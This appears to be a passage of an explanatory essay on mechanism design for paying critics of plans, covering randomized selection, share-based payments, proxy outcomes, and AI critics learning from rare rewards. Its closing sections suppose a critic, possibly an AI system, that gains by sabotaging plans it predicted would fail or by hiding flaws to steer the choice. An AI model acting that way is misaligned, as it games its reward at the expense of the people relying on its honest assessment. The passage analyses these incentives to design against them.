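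Othman and Sandholm had noticed the problem in 2010. They studied a single expert, plans that either succeed or fail, and a selector who always runs the plan with the highest forecast of success. They wanted a payment rule that leads the expert to get the best plan chosen and to forecast that plan honestly, even if its other forecasts are wrong. No rule that treats success and failure symmetrically, such as the quadratic rule, can do this. Suppose plan A succeeds half the time and plan B one time in ten. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast earns 0.75 on average if A runs and 0.91 if B runs, because B's failure is easier to predict. The expert therefore earns more by forecasting that A is less likely to succeed than B, so that B is chosen. They also found asymmetric rules that work, which pay more for plans that are more likely to succeed.

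### Running some bad plans on purpose

Chen and colleagues fix this by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing the payment by that chance. In the worked example, an honest critic now earns 0.28 × (0.84/0.28) = 0.84 on average, and a critic who says 0.4 earns 0.64 × (0.68/0.64) = 0.68. The chance of running the plan cancels out, so the critic can't gain by changing that chance. In the solar example, the expert would earn the same 2/9 for its honest forecast of solar and lose 0.32 by lying about wind.

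They compare this with a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If students know which questions are likely to be marked, they neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and making the less likely ones count for more.

They also prove that the randomness is unavoidable. For honest forecasts about every option to earn strictly more than any others, whatever the selector goes on to do, the selector must give every option a positive chance of being chosen. With a single expert there are exceptions, but only for isolated forecasts. The result assumes that experts care only about their average payment, and that those in a market consider one forecast at a time. An expert who plans ahead may mislead other traders and profit from correcting them later.

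The chance can be as small as the selector likes, but the payments grow as it shrinks. In the next table, the honest forecast is 0.8 and a failure costs the selector 100.

| Chance that the plan runs | Payment if it runs and fails | Chance that the critic gets nothing | Average damage from running it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28% | 3.43 | 72% | 22.4 |
| 10% | 9.60 | 90% | 8 |
| 1% | 96 | 99% | 0.8 |
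| 0.1% | 960 | 99.9% | 0.08 |

The critic is paid 0.84 on average in every row, almost twice what the payer spent on the critic who reported 0.4. But that critic's understatement let the plan run 64% of the time, at an average cost of 51.2.

A critic may not want to be paid 96 once in a hundred plans and nothing otherwise, and the payer may not be able to afford the 96. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that moves the payer's risk to a third party. Insurance doesn't prevent the damage from carrying out a bad plan. A retailer can run an occasional bad advertising campaign, but nobody should build even one in a thousand dangerous reactors to give critics a reason to be honest.

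The selector also has to keep its word, but once it believes that a plan will probably fail, it would rather cancel the test to avoid both the damage and the payment. Chen and colleagues concede that a promise to take bad options may not be credible. A public random draw would help. The selector can set the odds after seeing the forecasts, provided that critics trust it to give every option some chance and to adjust the payments for the odds.

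Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* argues that cancelling a change at random costs much less than making one that looked bad, and suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a decision market would have approved. These rejections show what happens without a change that looked good, but they don't test a critic who said that a plan would fail, because the rejected plans never run.

### Forecasts that depend on why the plan ran

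Hanson meant his 5% to solve a different problem. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* describes how traders set prices, news may then arrive, and the selector then decides in light of that news. (Futarchy is Hanson's name for government by decision markets.) One of his standard examples, recounted in *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, is a market on a company's share price if the board fires the chief executive. Boards often fire people after discovering trouble, so traders may expect a low price after a firing even if the firing itself would help.

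The blogger Dynomight considers this fatal. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* compares such prices with the finding that people with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. People with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, so the figure is weak evidence of what a vitamin pill would do.

The same confusion can make an honest critic misleading. Suppose a plan fails 10% of the time if a supplier is sound and 70% of the time if it isn't, and the two cases are equally likely. If the critic expects the selector to learn whether the supplier is sound and run the plan only if it is, the critic's honest forecast of failure, given that the plan runs, is 10%. The risk of going ahead today is 40%, so a selector who takes the forecast as that risk underestimates it by 30 points. The error disappears if a random draw alone decides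 whether the plan runs and takes place after all the information is in.

### Paying critics in shares

A selector who won't run bad plans can elicit less information from an expert. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, suppose that an expert recommends a plan and forecasts its results, and that the selector always follows the recommendation. They prove that a payment which never rewards a bad recommendation can strictly reward the expert only for recommending the best plan and stating its expected value. It can't also reward an accurate forecast of how the plan might go wrong, because the expert would then favour predictable plans. For example, if the best plan has four equally likely results and a bad plan has one certain result, an expert who forecasts honestly under the quadratic rule earns 0.25 for the best plan and 1 for the bad one.

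The payments that do work are equivalent to giving or selling the expert shares in the selector's project. Suppose a share pays 1 if the chosen plan succeeds, and the price starts at zero and rises by half a unit per share bought. An expert who thinks the plan has a 70% chance of success buys until the price reaches 0.7. The resulting 1.4 shares cost 0.49 and pay 0.98 on average, for an expected profit of 0.49. The purchase reveals the expert's estimate. The expert also wants the best plan to be chosen, because a plan with a 20% chance would bring an expected profit of only 0.04.

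Chen and colleagues reach a similar result for a single expert. With at least two options, a payment that elicits the selector's favourite exists exactly when a convex function can represent the selector's preferences. Roughly, this means the selector never prefers a random mix of two plans to the better one. A selector who maximises expected value meets this condition. Chen and colleagues leave open how to share credit among several experts.

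Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their result to several experts and conclude that no expert may profit from the project's failure, provided that the others' reports don't rule out any view the expert might hold. Critics, however, are usually pictured as profiting from failure. Suppose plan A fails 90% of the time and plan B 30%, and a critic earns 20 whenever the plan that runs fails as it predicted. The critic earns 18 on average if the selector picks A and 6 if the selector picks B, so it does better by hiding A's flaw until the choice is made.

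This objection doesn't apply to software bug bounties, because the crash or break-in happens in a test, whatever the owner decides to do with the software. Oesterheld and Conitzer's payments can likewise reward accurate predictions of evidence that the selector sees before choosing.

A critic's share in a plan has to cover losses as well as gains. Suppose a plan has a 20% chance of gaining 100 and an 80% chance of losing 100. A critic who gets 1% of any gain but bears none of the loss expects 0.2 if the plan runs and nothing if the selector drops it, so the critic has reason to stay silent about flaws. If the payer adds a flat fee of 1 and the critic also bears 1% of any loss, the critic gets 2 if the plan succeeds, 0 if it fails and 1 if it is dropped. The critic then expects 0.4 if the plan runs and 1 if it is dropped.

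However, a critic who did nothing still gets the fee. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that shares can't pay experts according to how much they change the selector's mind, and that an expert whose information turns out to be useless still expects a profit. They suggest setting each expert's stake beforehand, based on how much the selector would pay to learn what that expert knows.

### Substitutes for the outcome

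The difficulty disappears if the payer can score the critic against something that happens whether or not the plan goes ahead. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) gives such a payment for recommendations. Suppose a critic advises a farmer to plant a drought-tolerant crop. Rainfall doesn't depend on what the farmer plants, so the payer can work out afterwards what the crop would have earned and pay accordingly, even if the farmer planted something else. This doesn't work for a factory's opening date, which exists only if someone builds the factory.

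When a plan may never be carried out, the payer needs a substitute for its outcome, such as a simulation, a pilot run or a later expert review. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) takes this approach. The payer has to commit to the substitute before hearing the critic. The critic then forecasts the substitute's result, and the quadratic rule scores that forecast as usual. But the selector still has to work out what the forecast implies about the plan itself.

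Suppose the pilot of a flawed plan fails 50% of the time and the pilot of a sound plan 10% of the time. A critic who is 80% sure the plan is flawed will, if honest, give the pilot a 42% chance of failing, and the selector can work back from that to the critic's 80%. If pilots of flawed plans in fact fail only 30% of the time and the critic knows it, the critic will say 26%. A selector who still believes the 50% figure will then conclude that the plan is only 40% likely to be flawed. A flaw that appears only at full scale doesn't change the pilot's result, so the critic has no reason to mention it.

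Simulation has the same weakness, although it can be an excellent substitute when it runs the real thing, as DARPA's contest did with programs. Expert review can cover plans that nobody could test safely, but it teaches critics to predict the experts' opinions. The payer can keep review cheap by sending a random tenth of the plans to reviewers and multiplying the payments for those plans by ten. This is the same correction as before, but the random choice determines which plans people review, as with the repeat readings in Gujarat, so no bad plan has to run.

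*Beyond Self-Resolution* also credits Hudson (2024) with a remedy that uses a second critic. Each critic earns its own score minus the other's. If both know the chance of failure is 0.8 and report it, each earns zero. Suppose one reports 0.4 instead and the selector acts on the more optimistic forecast. The plan now runs 64% of the time, but the critic that understated the risk loses 0.64 × (0.84 − 0.68), or about 0.10 on average. Because the selector acts on the more optimistic forecast, a critic also can't block a good plan with a false warning that nobody tests. The scheme depends on the critics knowing the same things. A critic that knows more can still gain by steering the selector to the plan on which its advantage is greatest. And when both earn zero for an honest report, neither has much reason to look for flaws.

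### Learning from rare payments

The proofs assume critics already know which forecast scores best. An AI critic would have to learn it from its rewards. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated software agents that each held part of the information needed for a decision. A selector combined their forecasts, picked an option at random with probabilities based on them, and saw only that option's result. The agents earned scores divided by the probability of picking that option, and they learned to solve the task. They were small programs making a simple choice, not language models judging long plans.

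Rare, large rewards slow this kind of learning. In the worked example, an honest critic earns an average of 0.16 more per plan than one that says 0.4. The standard error of the honest critic's average reward falls to 0.16 after two or three plans if plans always run, about 80 if they run 28% of the time, and almost 3,000 if they run 1% of the time. A developer can run 3,000 trials on short programs, but not on building projects. Noisy votes from the judge may already have held back DeepMind's critic, and rare, large rewards would be much noisier.

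### Critics with a hand in the result

A critic who has forecast failure can earn more by causing it. Under the plain quadratic rule, a critic who puts the chance of failure at 0.8 earns 0.6 more if the plan fails than if it succeeds. Dividing by the chance of running raises that gap to 2.14 when the chance is 28%, and to 60 when it is 1%. This remedy for understatement therefore makes sabotage more tempting for the plans that run only as a test. The payer should keep these critics from helping to carry out the plans, including any AI system that would otherwise do both jobs. Chen and colleagues mention scoring rules by Shi and others that reward forecasters only for helpful interference. Shares in the project have a similar effect, since their owner wants it to succeed.

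Other critics care which plan the selector picks. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes compensating them. The payer adds to the expert's score whatever the expert loses from the selector's decision, so the expert gains nothing by manipulating the choice. The model covers forecasts of events that the decision doesn't affect, such as demand for a product, and the payer has to know how much each option is worth to the expert. In the two-plan race for a prize of 90, a proposer who also acts as critic would have to receive 90 when its rival wins. It could then judge the rival's plan fairly, but it would have no financial reason to write a good plan of its own.
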